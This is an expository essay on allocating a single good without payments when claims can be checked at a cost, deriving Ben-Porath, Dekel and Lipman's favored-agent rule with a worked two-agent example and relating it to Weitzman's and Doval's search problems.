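# Allocating a Scarce Resource Among Competing Agents Whose Claims Can Be Checked at a Cost

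## Allocating a good without payments when claims can be checked

A funding agency has one research grant to give and several applicants. The agency would like to fund the project with the best prospects, but each applicant knows far more about his own prospects than the agency does, and each wants the money whether or not his project is the best. Selling the grant to the highest bidder would make no sense. The agency can investigate an applicant by reading his records, hiring outside evaluators, or reviewing his progress to date, but this costs money, so it would rather not investigate everybody. It has to decide whom to investigate and who should get the grant.

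Economists call this problem *allocation with costly verification*. It belongs to mechanism design, the part of economic theory that studies what rules to set for people who hold private information and act in their own interest. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, found the best rule for allocating a single good, and Bayrak et al. (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, credit them with the first formal model of the problem. Their examples include the grant, a government choosing a town for a new hospital, a venture capital firm choosing among startups, and a dean with one job slot that several departments want. Erlanson and Kleiner (2024), in *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification*, add work permits for skilled immigrants, whose value to the host country depends on things like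 education and work experience.

In all of these cases, an outsider could find out the private information with some effort. Most of mechanism design deals with private preferences, which nobody can audit. But Erlanson and Kleiner (2019), in *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions*, point out that private information often rests on hard facts. For example, the number of patients a town would send to a new hospital is a fact, even if the town has an incentive to exaggerate it.

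### Why the highest claim cannot simply win

If the agency asks each applicant how good his project is and funds the highest answer, with no penalty for exaggerating, every applicant will claim the highest possible value. Suppose there are two applicants, and the value of each project to the agency is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If both answered honestly, an applicant whose project is worth 0.3 would win only when his rival's project is worth less than 0.3, which happens 30 percent of the time. If he reported 1 instead, he would be almost certain to win. His rival has the same incentive, so both report 1 and the agency flips a coin between them. On average it funds a project worth 0.5, the same as if it had never asked. Ben-Porath and colleagues write that under this rule "each agent would claim to have type 1", where an agent's *type* is the private information he holds,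 here the value of his project.

If the agency never investigates, a better questionnaire won't help it choose, because an applicant's chances depend only on what he says. All applicants want the good, so weak and strong ones will both give whichever answer offers the best chance of getting it, and their chances won't depend on their quality. The agency can therefore do no better than pick the applicant whose expected quality was highest before anyone spoke. Ben-Porath and colleagues reach the same conclusion for investigations so unreliable that they reveal nothing.

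So the ability to investigate is the only thing that makes the applicants' statements worth hearing.

### The model

The *principal* owns the good, decides who gets it, and pays for investigations. The *agents* are the parties that want it. An agent's *value*, written t, is what the principal gains if that agent receives the good. This is separate from what the good is worth to the agent. For example, a researcher may badly want a grant for a project that has no hope of succeeding. Only the agent knows his value. The principal knows how likely different values are, and the agents' values are independent, so the principal can't learn about one agent's value from another's. The principal gets nothing from keeping the good.

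A *claim* is the value an agent reports, true or not. A *check* is an inspection that reveals the agent's value perfectly and costs the principal c, the *checking cost*, which may differ from agent to agent. When the principal checks an agent and then gives him the good, it gets his *net value*, t − c. The check comes before the award; *Mechanism Design with Ex-Post Verification* treats the case in which the agent's value is revealed only afterwards. The principal has *commitment*, meaning that it can announce a rule and bind itself to follow it.

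Checks cost the agent nothing in this model, though the same three economists have since studied agents for whom producing evidence is costly (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2026, *Supplementary Appendix*). With no payments, fines or paperwork, a rule can affect an agent only by changing his chance of getting the good. How much he wants the good therefore doesn't matter to the analysis. An applicant who sees the grant as a pleasant extra and one whose career depends on it both want the highest chance they can get.

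That chance is the central quantity. An agent's *win probability*, p(t), is the chance that he receives the good when his value is t and everybody is honest, averaged over the other agents' possible values. Let q(t) be the part of that chance in which he receives the good after a check. The principal then wants to make the following sum, taken over all agents, as large as possible:

expected value of [ p(t) · t − q(t) · c ]

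The first term is what the principal gains from whoever gets the good, and the second is what it spends on checks.

A rule is *incentive compatible* if no agent gains by lying when the others tell the truth. For an agent whose true value is t′ and who considers claiming t, this means

p(t′) ≥ p(t) − q(t).

The left side is the agent's chance of winning if he is honest. The right side is his chance if he lies. A claim of t wins with probability p(t), but with probability q(t) the win comes only after a check, which would expose him. Suppose honest agents with a value of 0.2 win 20 percent of the time, and of every 100 claims of 0.9, 90 win. To keep the agents with a value of 0.2 honest, the principal must leave at most 20 of those 90 unchecked, so it must check at least 70.

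The true value t′ does not appear on the right-hand side, so a given lie is worth the same to everyone who might tell it. This is unusual in mechanism design, and it makes the problem much easier to solve than it looks.

### Why truthful rules are enough

Requiring agents to report honestly narrows the search for the best procedure. Without this requirement, a principal could run several rounds of interviews, check some agents between rounds, and discount everything it hears. There are too many such procedures to compare them all.

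The standard solution is the *revelation principle*, which says that for any complicated procedure, some rule under which agents just report the truth achieves the same result. For example, if every applicant exaggerates by 0.2 and the funder knows it and subtracts 0.2, the funder could ask for the true number and skip the subtraction. The general argument starts from any procedure and any equilibrium of it, meaning a way of behaving for each agent that is his best response to the others. The principal now asks each agent for his value and simulates the old procedure, acting for each agent as he would have acted with the value he reported. An agent who reports truthfully gets what he got before. If he lies, he gets what he could have had under the old procedure by acting as if he had a different value, which he had already chosen not to do.

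Ben-Porath and colleagues warn that this argument, in its usual form, does not cover procedures with checks. A liar can copy what another agent says, but a check still reveals the liar's own value. Suppose an agent with a value of 0.3 claims 0.9, and the old procedure prescribes a check followed by a second interview. The check shows 0.3. To simulate the rest of the procedure, the principal must decide what an agent with a value of 0.9 would say in an interview after a check had shown a value of 0.3. This question has no answer, because a check would never show 0.3 for such an agent.

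Their repair, in the online appendix, is to let the principal choose at that point any continuation that was open to the liar. Whatever it chooses, the liar could have brought about the same result himself under the old procedure, so that result is no better for him than what he gave up. Honesty is still a best response, and the principal is exactly as well off as before.

Ben-Porath and colleagues then strip the truthful rule down further:

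- The principal can carry out all its checks at once. When everyone is honest and checks are perfect, no check turns up a surprise, so the claims alone determine which checks a step-by-step procedure would have made.
- A caught liar gets nothing. Nobody lies in equilibrium, so the principal never has to carry out this punishment and the harshest one costs it nothing.
- The principal checks an agent only if he will get the good should his claim prove true. Checking someone who would lose anyway does nothing to keep him honest, and it still costs c.

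The remaining rules specify, for each set of claims, at most one agent to check and who gets the good if no agent is checked. So two probabilities per agent, p and q, are enough to describe any rule worth considering.

The reduction assumes that an agent can make any claim. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) studies settings where some agents cannot make some claims. Truthful rules are then guaranteed to be enough only if the possible lies are transitive, meaning that if a weak candidate can pass for a middling one, and a middling one for a strong one, then the weak candidate can pass for the strong one directly. Without this condition, finding the best procedure is computationally intractable in general, even with only two possible outcomes. In the grant problem, anyone can write any number on the form, so this difficulty does not arise.

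Honesty is an equilibrium of the truthful rule, but there may be others. *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (2026) proves, for mechanisms in general, that considering only truthful rules is safe in every environment if and only if the principal judges each rule by its best equilibrium. A principal who worries that agents will settle on a worse equilibrium therefore cannot assume that this restriction is safe.

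### Why there are no payments

The principal in the grant problem wants to give the grant to the agent who will do the most good with it. An auction, which most economists would suggest for allocating a scarce good, finds the agent who will pay the most, and that may be someone else. Ben-Porath and colleagues point out that in the extreme case, where what an agent would pay is unrelated to his value to the principal, an auction is equivalent to a lottery from the principal's point of view.

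There are also more practical reasons not to use payments. A firm that lets its divisions bid for a project takes back money it gave them to do their work. If a government builds a hospital partly to serve the poor, charging the towns for it defeats that purpose. A principal may also care how much money the agents have left after paying.

I would not read this as a proof that money never helps, and neither do they.

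They describe their assumption as the opposite extreme from the standard one, which allows payments and ignores checks. Where willingness to pay rises with value, a principal who rules out payments loses useful information and might do better with some mix of fees and checks.

### From Townsend's audits to competing agents

The idea of paying to verify a claim is older than the allocation problem. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, wanted to explain why many contracts are so crude. Firms issue bonds that pay a fixed sum unless the firm goes bankrupt, even though investors would seem to do best with payments that vary with the firm's profits. Similarly, insurance policies leave small losses uncovered.

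Townsend's explanation starts from two parties who want to share a risk. One has a random income that only he observes, and the other can learn it only through a costly audit. The contract fixes in advance when an audit takes place and how much money changes hands. Without an audit, the informed party would report whatever income made his payment smallest, so that payment must be a fixed amount. An audit takes place only when his income is low and he asks to pay less. This arrangement resembles a bond with bankruptcy for a firm, or insurance with a deductible for a household. Townsend also gives a forerunner of the revelation argument, in which any contract can be replaced by a "consistent" one that has the same final allocation and that the informed party has no incentive to depart from.

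Townsend's model has one agent and allows payments. The agent is tempted to understate his income, so the audits fall on low reports, and the size of the payment does much to keep him honest. Later work on costly state verification mostly kept to that pattern. Ben-Porath and colleagues changed both features by studying many agents without payments. Their agents are tempted to overstate their claims, so the principal is suspicious of high claims and can reward or punish agents only through the allocation of the good. Since there is only one good, raising one agent's chance of getting it lowers the chances of the others.

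### A running example

Suppose there are two agents, each with a value equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and checking either agent's claim costs 0.08.

If the principal could see both values for free, it would always choose the higher one. The chance that both values lie below x is x², so the higher value averages 2/3, or about 0.667, and no rule can do better than that. If the principal makes no checks, it gets the average value of a single agent, 0.5, as with the coin flip above. Claims and checks can therefore add at most 0.167, and one check costs nearly half of that.

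The simplest way to use checks is to apply the highest-claim rule and check the winner every time. A liar can then never win, so both agents are honest and the better one always gets the good. After the checking cost of 0.08, the principal receives 0.667 − 0.08 = 0.587. This is more than the 0.5 from flipping a coin, but if the checking cost were above 0.167, the coin flip would be better.

The principal cannot simply skip some of these checks, because an agent with a value near 0 almost never wins if he is honest, so he would lie if a higher claim had a real chance of going unchecked. To check an agent less often, the principal has to give him some chance of winning even when his value is low, which sometimes means passing over a better rival. The best rule does this for only one agent, the *favored agent*, whom the principal names in advance and who receives the good unchecked when no other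 claim is high enough.

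## The favored-agent rule and how its threshold is set

The rule that Ben-Porath and colleagues found has only two parameters, the favored agent and the threshold v*. Every agent reports his value. If no agent other than the favored one claims a net value above v*, the favored agent gets the good and the principal checks nobody. Otherwise, the principal checks whichever agent claims the highest net value, including the favored agent. That agent gets the good if his claim proves true.

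In the running example, the best threshold is 0.32. Agent 1, the favored one, gets the good unchecked unless agent 2 claims a value above 0.40, which is 0.32 net of the checking cost. The principal earns 0.608 on average, against 0.587 from always checking the higher claim. No other rule gives a higher average, and the next section explains why.

### Building the rule from a simpler one

Ben-Porath and colleagues motivate the rule by starting with a principal who always checks the top claim and then removing wasteful checks. The numbers here come from applying their steps to the running example.

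A principal who always checks sometimes pays 0.08 to confirm that an agent is worth only 0.05. The principal could instead check only when the top claim exceeds 0.08, and otherwise give the good to nobody. Agents still have no reason to lie, because nobody can win without a check. Both values fall below 0.08 less than 1 percent of the time, so the payoff rises only from 0.5867 to 0.5868.

Giving the good to nobody is also wasteful, since giving it to even a weak agent has some value. If both claims are below 0.08, the principal can pick an agent at random, which brings the payoff to 0.5871.

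The next and more important step is for the principal to always pick agent 1 when both claims are low. It then no longer needs to check agent 1 when he is the only one to claim more than 0.08. When agent 2 claims less than 0.08, agent 1 gets the good whatever he claims, so he gains nothing by exaggerating. The principal saves a check about 7 percent of the time and earns 0.5930. This is a favored-agent rule with a threshold of zero.

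Raising the threshold saves more checks, but the principal also passes over agent 2 more often when he is the better choice. The best threshold is 0.40, so the principal ignores agent 2 unless he claims more than that, and makes a check 60 percent of the time. Compared with always checking, this saves an average of 0.032 on checks and loses 0.011 by sometimes choosing the weaker agent, which brings the principal's expected payoff, net of checking costs, to 0.608.

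The rule helps most when checks are expensive. It beats the coin flip until the cost reaches 0.5, three times the cost at which always checking stops being worthwhile. At a cost of 0.3, for example, the principal checks someone only if agent 2 claims more than 0.775, and earns 0.522.

The advantage shrinks quickly as similar agents join. In the table, the checking cost stays at 0.08 and every agent has the same range of values.

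| Number of agents | Payoff from always checking the top claim | Payoff from the favored-agent rule | How often the principal checks nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5867 | 0.6080 | 40% |
| 3 | 0.6700 | 0.6764 | 16% |
| 5 | 0.7533 | 0.7540 | 2.6% |
| 10 | 0.8291 | 0.8291 | 0.03% |

The threshold is 0.32 in every row. With ten agents, at least one agent other than the favored one almost always clears it, and the favored-agent rule then does the same thing as always checking the agent with the strongest claim. A funder with a large pool of similar applicants therefore loses almost nothing by using the simpler rule. The favored-agent rule is worth using when the favored agent has few rivals, or when most of them are unlikely to clear the threshold.

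### Why lying does not pay

Agent 2 can win the good only after a check, so lying can never win it for him. If his value is above 0.40, telling the truth gives him a chance of winning. If it is below 0.40, he loses whatever he says.

If agent 2 claims less than 0.40, agent 1 gets the good even after admitting that his own project is worthless. If agent 2 claims more, agent 1 can win only by passing a check, which he would fail if he lied. A false claim therefore never improves agent 1's chances.

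The incentive condition from the previous section, p(t′) ≥ p(t) − q(t), holds here with equality. Agent 1 wins 40 times out of 100 if his value is below 0.40. If his value is 0.9, he wins 90 times out of 100, and the principal checks him first in 50 of those 90 cases. An agent 1 with a value below 0.40 who claimed 0.9 would therefore win only in the other 40 cases, as often as if he were honest.

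Honesty would remain a best choice for an agent even if he had seen all the other claims before making his own, a property economists call *ex post incentive compatibility*. Agents therefore don't need to work out what their rivals are likely to say. This requirement is stricter than the one in the previous section, where honesty only had to be best on average, but the principal gives up nothing by meeting it.

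However, an agent 2 with a value of 0.2 is indifferent between lying and telling the truth. If he claims 1, the principal wastes a check on him. If every agent 2 with a value below 0.40 did this, the principal's payoff would fall from 0.608 to 0.576, less than it would earn by always checking two honest agents. Ben-Porath and colleagues suggest that after catching a liar, the principal should pick another agent at random, check him, and give him the good only if he was honest. An agent with a low value then has a reason to be honest, in case someone else is caught. If everyone is honest, the extra check never happens and the outcome is the same as before.

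### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose agent 1 is favored and the best net value that anyone else has claimed is v. The principal has two options.

- It can give the good to agent 1 without a check. On average this earns E(t), where E stands for the expected value and t is agent 1's value.
- It can open a contest, in which the agent with the highest net value gets the good after a check. This earns E max(t − c, v), the average of whichever is larger, agent 1's net value or v.

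The contest becomes more attractive as v rises. The threshold is the v at which the principal is indifferent. Ben-Porath and colleagues express it through a number t*, which solves

E(t) = E max(t, t*) − c.

The threshold is then v* = t* − c. Substituting v = t* − c into the contest payoff gives E max(t − c, t* − c), the right-hand side of the equation.

In the running example, E(t) is 0.5 and E max(t, t*) is (1 + t*²)/2. So t*² = 2c = 0.16, which makes t* = 0.40 and v* = 0.32.

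There is a second way to write the equation, and it is easier to reason with. Move E(t) to the other side and the equation requires that the average of max(t, t*) − t equal c. That difference is zero whenever agent 1's value is above t*, and it is his shortfall, t* − t, whenever his value is below. So t* is the level at which agent 1's average shortfall is exactly the price of a check. If F(x) is the chance that his value is below x, this average shortfall is the area under F, and the condition becomes

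the integral of F(x), from the lowest possible value up to t*, equals c.

For the running example, F(x) = x, the area is t*²/2, and setting it equal to 0.08 gives 0.40 again.

The principal risks a shortfall by giving agent 1 the good unchecked, because agent 1 might turn out to be worse than the rejected rival. If the rival is weak, this risk is smaller than the cost of a check, so the principal should accept it.

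The principal must decide whether to hold a contest without using agent 1's claim. If a high claim from agent 1 could stop a contest, he would always make one. Ben-Porath and colleagues suggest imagining that the principal doesn't ask the favored agent for a report until another agent has cleared the threshold. Agent 1 then has no incentive to lie at any threshold, so the principal can choose the one with the highest expected value. If it set v* at 0.5, it would turn down contests with v between 0.32 and 0.5, which are worth more than the 0.5 that agent 1 brings on average. If it set v* at 0.2, it would hold contests with v between 0.2 and 0.32, which are worth less than that.

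The principal can end up worse off when a rival to the favored agent is worth more. Suppose agent 1 is worth 0.9 and agent 2 is worth 0.39. Agent 1 gets the good unchecked, and the principal earns 0.9. If agent 2 were worth 0.41 instead, his claim would trigger a check of agent 1, who would still get the good, but the principal would earn only 0.82 after the cost of checking. The principal would then prefer to skip the check, and a later section discusses whether it can be trusted not to. Before the claims come in, however, better agents always raise the principal's expected payoff. The principal could keep the old rule and treat each improved agent's claim as the lower claim that was equally rare before the improvement. The same agents would then win as often as before, and they would be worth more.

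### Which agent to favor

When the agents differ, the principal calculates t* for each one from that agent's distribution of values and checking cost c. The principal should favor the agent with the largest t* − c and use that difference as the threshold.

The choice between favoring agent i and favoring agent j at the same threshold makes no difference if a third agent clears the threshold, or if i and j both do, because the principal then holds the same contest either way. If no agent clears it, the favored one gets the good, so it is better to favor the agent whose value is higher on average when it falls below the threshold. If only i clears it, favoring i saves the cost of checking him, and likewise for j. So a good agent to favor has a fairly high average value below the threshold and is expensive to check. Both qualities raise t* − c, and Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that the best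 agent to favor is the one with the highest t* − c.

A higher checking cost can make an agent the one to favor. Suppose agent 2 in the running example costs 0.18 to check, while agent 1 still costs 0.08. Then t* − c is 0.32 for agent 1 and 0.42 for agent 2, so the principal should favor agent 2. This earns 0.596, while favoring agent 1 with his own best threshold earns only 0.571. The principal checks the favored agent's claims least often, so it makes sense to favor the agent whose checks cost most. In the area formula, each extra unit of cost raises t* by 1/F(t*), which is at least one, so t* − c can't fall when c rises.

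A better distribution of values also helps an agent become the favored one. In an early draft, Ben-Porath and colleagues consider a case in which agent 1's value is between 0 and 1, agent 2's is between 0 and 2, and both are equally costly to check. The principal favors agent 2 at every checking cost. Once the cost reaches 0.25, agent 1 can't clear the threshold even with a value of 1, so the principal always gives the good to agent 2, even though agent 1 has the higher value a quarter of the time.

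Less risky agents are also better candidates for the favored agent. If the principal already knows that an agent is worth exactly 0.5, it never needs to check him. His t* − c is 0.5, compared with 0.32 for an agent whose value is spread between 0 and 1 with the same average.

I find the role of the best outcomes more surprising, or rather the lack of one.

The area formula uses F only up to t*, so the distribution of values above t* doesn't affect who is favored or where the threshold lies. For example, a venture capital firm might be choosing between two startups. Startup A is the usual agent with a value between 0 and 1. Startup B is the same, except that any value above 0.40 is multiplied by ten, which raises its average value from 0.5 to 4.28. Both have a t* of 0.40, so the firm is indifferent about which to favor. If B is very valuable, it will say so, and the firm will fund it with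 or without a check. The choice of which startup to favor affects the firm's profit only through the checks it saves and what it gets when both startups are weak, and those are the same for A and B.

### What being favored is worth

In the running example, agent 1 wins 58 percent of the time and agent 2 wins 42 percent, though they are equally good. But the favored agent isn't always the likelier winner. Ben-Porath and colleagues give an example where agent 1 is worth 1 on average and is prohibitively expensive to check, while agent 2 costs almost nothing to check and has a value equally likely to be anywhere between 0.99 and 1.99. Agent 1's t* − c is 1 and agent 2's is about 0.99, so the principal favors agent 1. But agent 2 clears the threshold about 99 percent of the time and then wins, because agent 1 is too expensive to check, so agent 1 gets the good only about 1 percent of the time.

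The favored agent is favored only in the sense that he would do no better if another agent were favored instead. A favored agent always wins when he has the highest net value, and sometimes when he doesn't. If another agent were favored, he could win only if he had the highest net value.

This gives agents a reason to make themselves hard to check. A research group could keep messy records, or a division could adopt accounts that outsiders can't follow. If agent 2 in the running example raises his checking cost from 0.08 to 0.18, he becomes the favored agent and his chance of winning rises from 42 to 58 percent. The principal's payoff drops from 0.608 to 0.596.

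An agent who raises the cost of checking him without becoming favored only hurts himself, since his net value falls. If he is already favored, a further increase helps him by raising the threshold that others must clear, but hurts him by lowering his net value in any contest. For two agents whose values have the same distribution, Ben-Porath and colleagues find that the favored agent gains overall if high values are more common than low ones and loses if they are less common. In the running example, all values are equally common, so the two effects cancel and the favored agent wins 58 percent of the time no matter how much he raises his checking cost.

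So the rule is optimal when the agents can't influence the checking costs. Ben-Porath and colleagues acknowledge that when agents can influence them, the principal may do better with a modified rule that doesn't reward obstruction, but they don't work one out.

### When the principal can keep the good

The principal often has a use for the good itself, though we have assumed so far that it doesn't. For example, a funding agency can save the money for next year, and a dean can leave a post empty.

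Suppose the principal gains R by keeping the good. Ben-Porath and colleagues handle this case by adding an imaginary "agent 0" who is worth R and costs nothing to check, so his t* − c is R. As before, the principal favors the agent with the largest t* − c, who may now be agent 0.

If agent 0 is favored, the principal keeps the good unless someone claims a net value above R, in which case it checks the agent with the highest such claim before giving him the good. This is like an auction with a reserve price. If a real agent is favored, R has no effect on the rule, and the principal never keeps the good.

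The switch between these two cases is abrupt, and in the running example it comes at R = 0.32. Just below that point, agent 1 wins 58 percent of the time and often gets the good without a check. Just above it, the principal checks every winner, each agent wins 42 percent of the time, and the principal keeps the good the remaining 16 percent. The principal's payoff doesn't jump, since both rules give the principal 0.608 at R = 0.32.

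With R = 0.3, the principal will sometimes give the good to an agent who is worth 0.1, even though keeping it would yield 0.3. It accepts this because a favored agent who had to prove he was worth more than 0.3 would need checking every time he won. With R = 0.4, the principal keeps the good when both claims are low. Agents are worth 0.5 on average, but the principal has learned by then that both are worth less than 0.48. Favoring agent 0 earns 0.624 in this case, compared with 0.608 for favoring agent 1.

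### The same formula in the theory of search

The definition of t* resembles a well-known formula for a problem with no liars in it. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, imagined a searcher, Pandora, facing a row of closed boxes. Each box contains an unknown reward, and she knows only how likely the different rewards are. She can open boxes one at a time, paying a cost for each, and when she stops she keeps the best reward she has found. Weitzman gave each box a *reservation price* z, the sure reward at which she would be indifferent between taking it and opening the box. Leaving aside delays and interest, which he also covers, it solves

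z = E max(t, z) − c.

The searcher's best strategy is to open boxes in order of their reservation prices, starting with the highest, and to stop when the best reward found so far exceeds the reservation price of every closed box.

The equation for the reservation price z has the same right-hand side as the equation for t*, but has z instead of E(t) on the left. This reverses the effects of cost and risk, so a higher cost lowers z and raises t*, while more risk raises z and lowers t*. The reservation price doesn't depend on how low the values below it are, whereas t* doesn't depend on how high the values above it are. In the running example, z is 0.60 and t* is 0.40, symmetrical around the average value of 0.5.

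Weitzman's example shows the difference. A company can develop a technology called alpha, which costs 15 and is equally likely to save 100 or 55. Or it can develop omega, which costs 20 and has a 20 percent chance of saving 240 but otherwise saves nothing. Alpha is cheaper, safer and better on average, but the company should develop omega first because, ignoring delays and interest, omega's reservation price is 140 and alpha's is 70. Now suppose that two rival teams own the technologies, that each team already knows what its own would save, and that the costs are what the company would pay to check their claims. The value of t* − c is 70 for alpha and 5 for omega, so the company should favor alpha. Pandora opens a box hoping to find a value high enough to let her stop searching. The company doesn't need to search for high values, because a team that has one will report it. It pays for checks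 to avoid choosing a technology that would save little.

Weitzman's searcher can't take a box without opening it. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, dropped this restriction. In her example, a student choosing among schools that have admitted him can enroll in one without spending the time and effort to visit it. Each box has a reservation price and what Doval calls a *backup value*. The backup value is the value of the sure alternative at which the searcher is indifferent between opening the box and taking it unopened, and its formula is the same as the one for t*. Ben-Porath and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, the definition had not appeared in the search literature before Doval's work.

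For a single box with the values and cost of the running example, the searcher should take the box unopened if her sure alternative is worth less than 0.40, open it if the alternative is worth between 0.40 and 0.60, and take the alternative without opening the box if it is worth more than 0.60. The principal has no such upper limit. If agent 2 claims 0.9, the principal still compares this with agent 1's claim, because reading a claim costs nothing and the principal pays to check only the agent who is about to win, whereas the searcher pays to open the box even when its contents disappoint her.

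With several boxes, Doval's problem becomes much harder than the principal's. Suppose the student has two offers, and a visit to either school costs 0.25. School A is worth 1, 2 or 5, with chances of 25, 50 and 25 percent, and school B is worth 0 or 3 with equal chances. School A has the higher reservation price, 4 against 2.5, so in Weitzman's model he visits A first. But if he can enroll without a visit, he should visit B first. If B is worth 0, he enrolls at A without visiting it, and if B is worth 3, he visits A and picks the better school. Doval adds a third school to show that the right order can depend on what the student finds on the first visit, so no fixed ranking of the boxes works in general. The principal avoids these complications because it can use the agents' claims to decide whom to check, and it never needs more than one check.

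The survey *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) credits Doval with popularizing this version of the problem in both economics and computer science. *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022) proves that every set of unopened boxes has a threshold for the value of the searcher's sure alternative. If the alternative is worth more than the threshold, she never takes a box unopened and can follow Weitzman's rule. If it is worth less, her expected payoff doesn't depend on it. The favored-agent rule has a similar property when the principal can keep the good. In the running example, the principal's payoff stays at 0.608 for every R up to 0.32 and then rises.

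### Evidence from organizations and the laboratory

Ben-Porath and colleagues believe that organizations already use something like their rule. A manager picking a unit to lead a new project usually has a default in mind, and will look closely at another unit only if that unit makes a strong case. They offer this as an impression, without data. They also expect real defaults to differ from the calculated ones. For instance, the default may just be the unit with the most experience.

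They give a political reason why a principal might avoid the rule altogether. A government that announced a favored town for its new hospital would face protests from all the other towns, even if it had chosen by the right formula. Divisions that already suspect the head office of bias would take the naming of a favored division as proof. A principal may therefore prefer to treat all agents alike and accept the extra cost of checking, which appears from the table above to be small when there are many similar agents.

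The closest laboratory evidence comes from a related problem. In *A Mechanism Design Approach to Government Funding Allocation in Pharmaceutical R&D*, Xu, Zhou and Zhu recruited 396 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to play drug companies applying for public money. Each company knew its development cost and reported a figure to the funder, which made no checks and relied on the size of its payments to make honesty worthwhile. Under the rule that theory recommends, reported costs did not differ significantly from true costs, and they were more accurate than under two common alternatives: equal funding for every project below a cost limit, and an auction that funds the cheapest projects first.

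However, the funder did not earn significantly more than it did with the auction. People in the auction distorted their reports in a way that happened to help the funder, and a second experiment traced this to their dislike of risk and uncertainty.

This is mildly encouraging for rules that depend on honest reports, since ordinary people reported honestly when they benefited from it. But Xu and colleagues did not test checks or a favored agent. Under the favored-agent rule, agents below the threshold gain nothing by being honest, and the experiment does not show what people do when lying and telling the truth leave them equally well off.

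## Why no more complicated rule does better

Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that no rule earns the principal more than the best favored-agent rule. This includes rules that favor different agents depending on how high the top claim is, check some claims only half the time, or let a middling claim win now and then so that weaker agents have less reason to lie. They also identify all the optimal rules. Each is a favored-agent rule with the right agent and threshold, a random choice among several of these, or a rule that gives every agent the same chances of winning and of being checked as one of these does. In the running example the agents are identical, so the principal earns 0.608 whether it favors agent 1, favors agent 2, or tosses a coin to decide whom to favor.

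### The worst-treated honest agent

The honesty condition, p(t′) ≥ p(t) − q(t), must hold for every true value t′ and every false claim t, so there are infinitely many conditions for each agent. But a given lie gives an agent the same chance of getting the resource whatever his true value. If the lie would tempt him at any value, it would also tempt him at the value where honesty gives him the lowest chance. So the principal only has to keep him honest at that value.

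Let φ be the agent's lowest win probability across all the values he might have. Call it his *guarantee*, because an honest agent wins at least that often whatever he is worth. The conditions then collapse into φ ≥ p(t) − q(t) for every claim t. Checks cost money, so the principal makes as few as this allows:

q(t) = p(t) − φ.

In the running example, agent 1's guarantee is 0.40 and agent 2's is 0.

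### What a guarantee buys

Replacing q(t) with p(t) − φ in the principal's objective turns each agent's part, the expected value of p(t) · t − q(t) · c, into

expected value of [ p(t) · (t − c) ] + φ · c.

The principal's payoff is what it would earn if it checked every winner, plus the cost of the checks it can skip. Guaranteeing an agent a higher chance of winning saves more on checks. But the agent must then win at least that often even when his project is hopeless, so the good goes to weak agents more often.

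In the running example, each agent costs 0.08 to check, so only the sum of their guarantees matters. If the sum is g, the refund is 0.08g, and the best rule with those guarantees loses g³/6 by sometimes choosing a weaker winner.

| Sum of the guarantees | Saved on checks | Lost through weaker winners | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.587 |
| 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.601 |
| 0.4 | 0.032 | 0.011 | 0.608 |
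| 0.6 | 0.048 | 0.036 | 0.599 |
| 0.8 | 0.064 | 0.085 | 0.565 |
| 1 | 0.080 | 0.167 | 0.500 |

The top row is the rule of always checking the higher claim, and the bottom row is the coin flip. Small guarantees reduce the principal's payoff only slightly because the principal can honor them when both agents are weak and it matters little who wins.

### From guarantees to a threshold

The principal would like to give the good to the agent with the highest net value, and loses least by departing from this when nobody has a strong claim. So the best way to honor a fixed set of guarantees should be to set a threshold. The agent with the highest net value wins if that value is above the threshold, and an agent below the threshold wins only as often as his guarantee requires.

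Ben-Porath and colleagues prove this by taking a rule without this shape and improving it. Suppose agent 1 won more often with a value of 0.3 than with a value of 0.7. The principal could swap how it treats the two values. Because they are equally likely and the agents' values are independent, agent 2's chances would not change. Agent 1's guarantee would not change either, but he would win more often when his value is higher. So under the best rule, an agent's win probability never falls as his value rises, and each agent has a cutoff above which he wins more often than he is guaranteed to.

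If two agents are both above their cutoffs, the one with the higher net value must win. The other agent's chance of winning is higher than it needs to be, and the principal would gain by reducing it.

It is harder to show that an agent below his cutoff never beats one above his. Suppose agent 2, worth 0.2, sometimes beats agent 1 when agent 1 is worth 0.9. Agent 2's chance of winning can't be lowered, so if the principal takes this win away, he must give agent 2 another. If agent 1 sometimes beats agent 2 when agent 1 is worth only 0.6, which is still above agent 1's cutoff, the principal can let agent 2 win then instead. Agent 2 wins as often as before, and agent 1 wins when he is worth 0.9 rather than 0.6. When no direct trade exists, Ben-Porath and colleagues build an indirect one from four small shifts in who wins.

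We still need to show that all agents share one cutoff in terms of net value. Suppose agent 2's cutoff were higher than agent 1's, and both net values fell between the two cutoffs, with agent 2's net value the higher. Agent 1 couldn't win, because his chance of winning is above the minimum the rule must give him and agent 2 is the better choice. Agent 2 couldn't win either, because he is below his cutoff while agent 1 is above his. Nobody would get the good, and the principal could do better by giving it to agent 1.

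### From a threshold to one favored agent

Any number of agents could still have guarantees. To see why only one should, we can hold the threshold fixed and vary the guarantees. What happens above the threshold stays the same, and the principal's payoff is linear in the guarantees, since each extra unit of an agent's guarantee adds a constant amount.

In the earlier variant of the running example, agent 1 costs 0.08 to check, agent 2 costs 0.18, and the threshold is 0.42. If the principal kept the good whenever both claims were low, it would earn 0.470. The largest guarantee it can give agent 1 is 0.60, the chance that agent 2 is below the threshold, and this raises the payoff to 0.569. The largest guarantee it can give agent 2 is 0.50, which raises the payoff to 0.596. Giving each agent half of its largest guarantee earns the midpoint of these two payoffs, 0.582. A mixture never earns more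 than the better of the choices it combines, so the principal need only consider the *extreme points*, the choices of guarantees that are not mixtures of other feasible choices.

At an extreme point, either one agent has the largest possible guarantee and the others have none, or nobody has one. To give an agent the largest possible guarantee, the principal must use the favored-agent rule, which lets him win whenever all the others are below the threshold, whatever he claims. If nobody has a guarantee, the principal keeps the good when all claims are low, which is the rule with a reserve price from the previous section. This wastes the good unless the principal has a use for it, in which case this rule can be the best choice.

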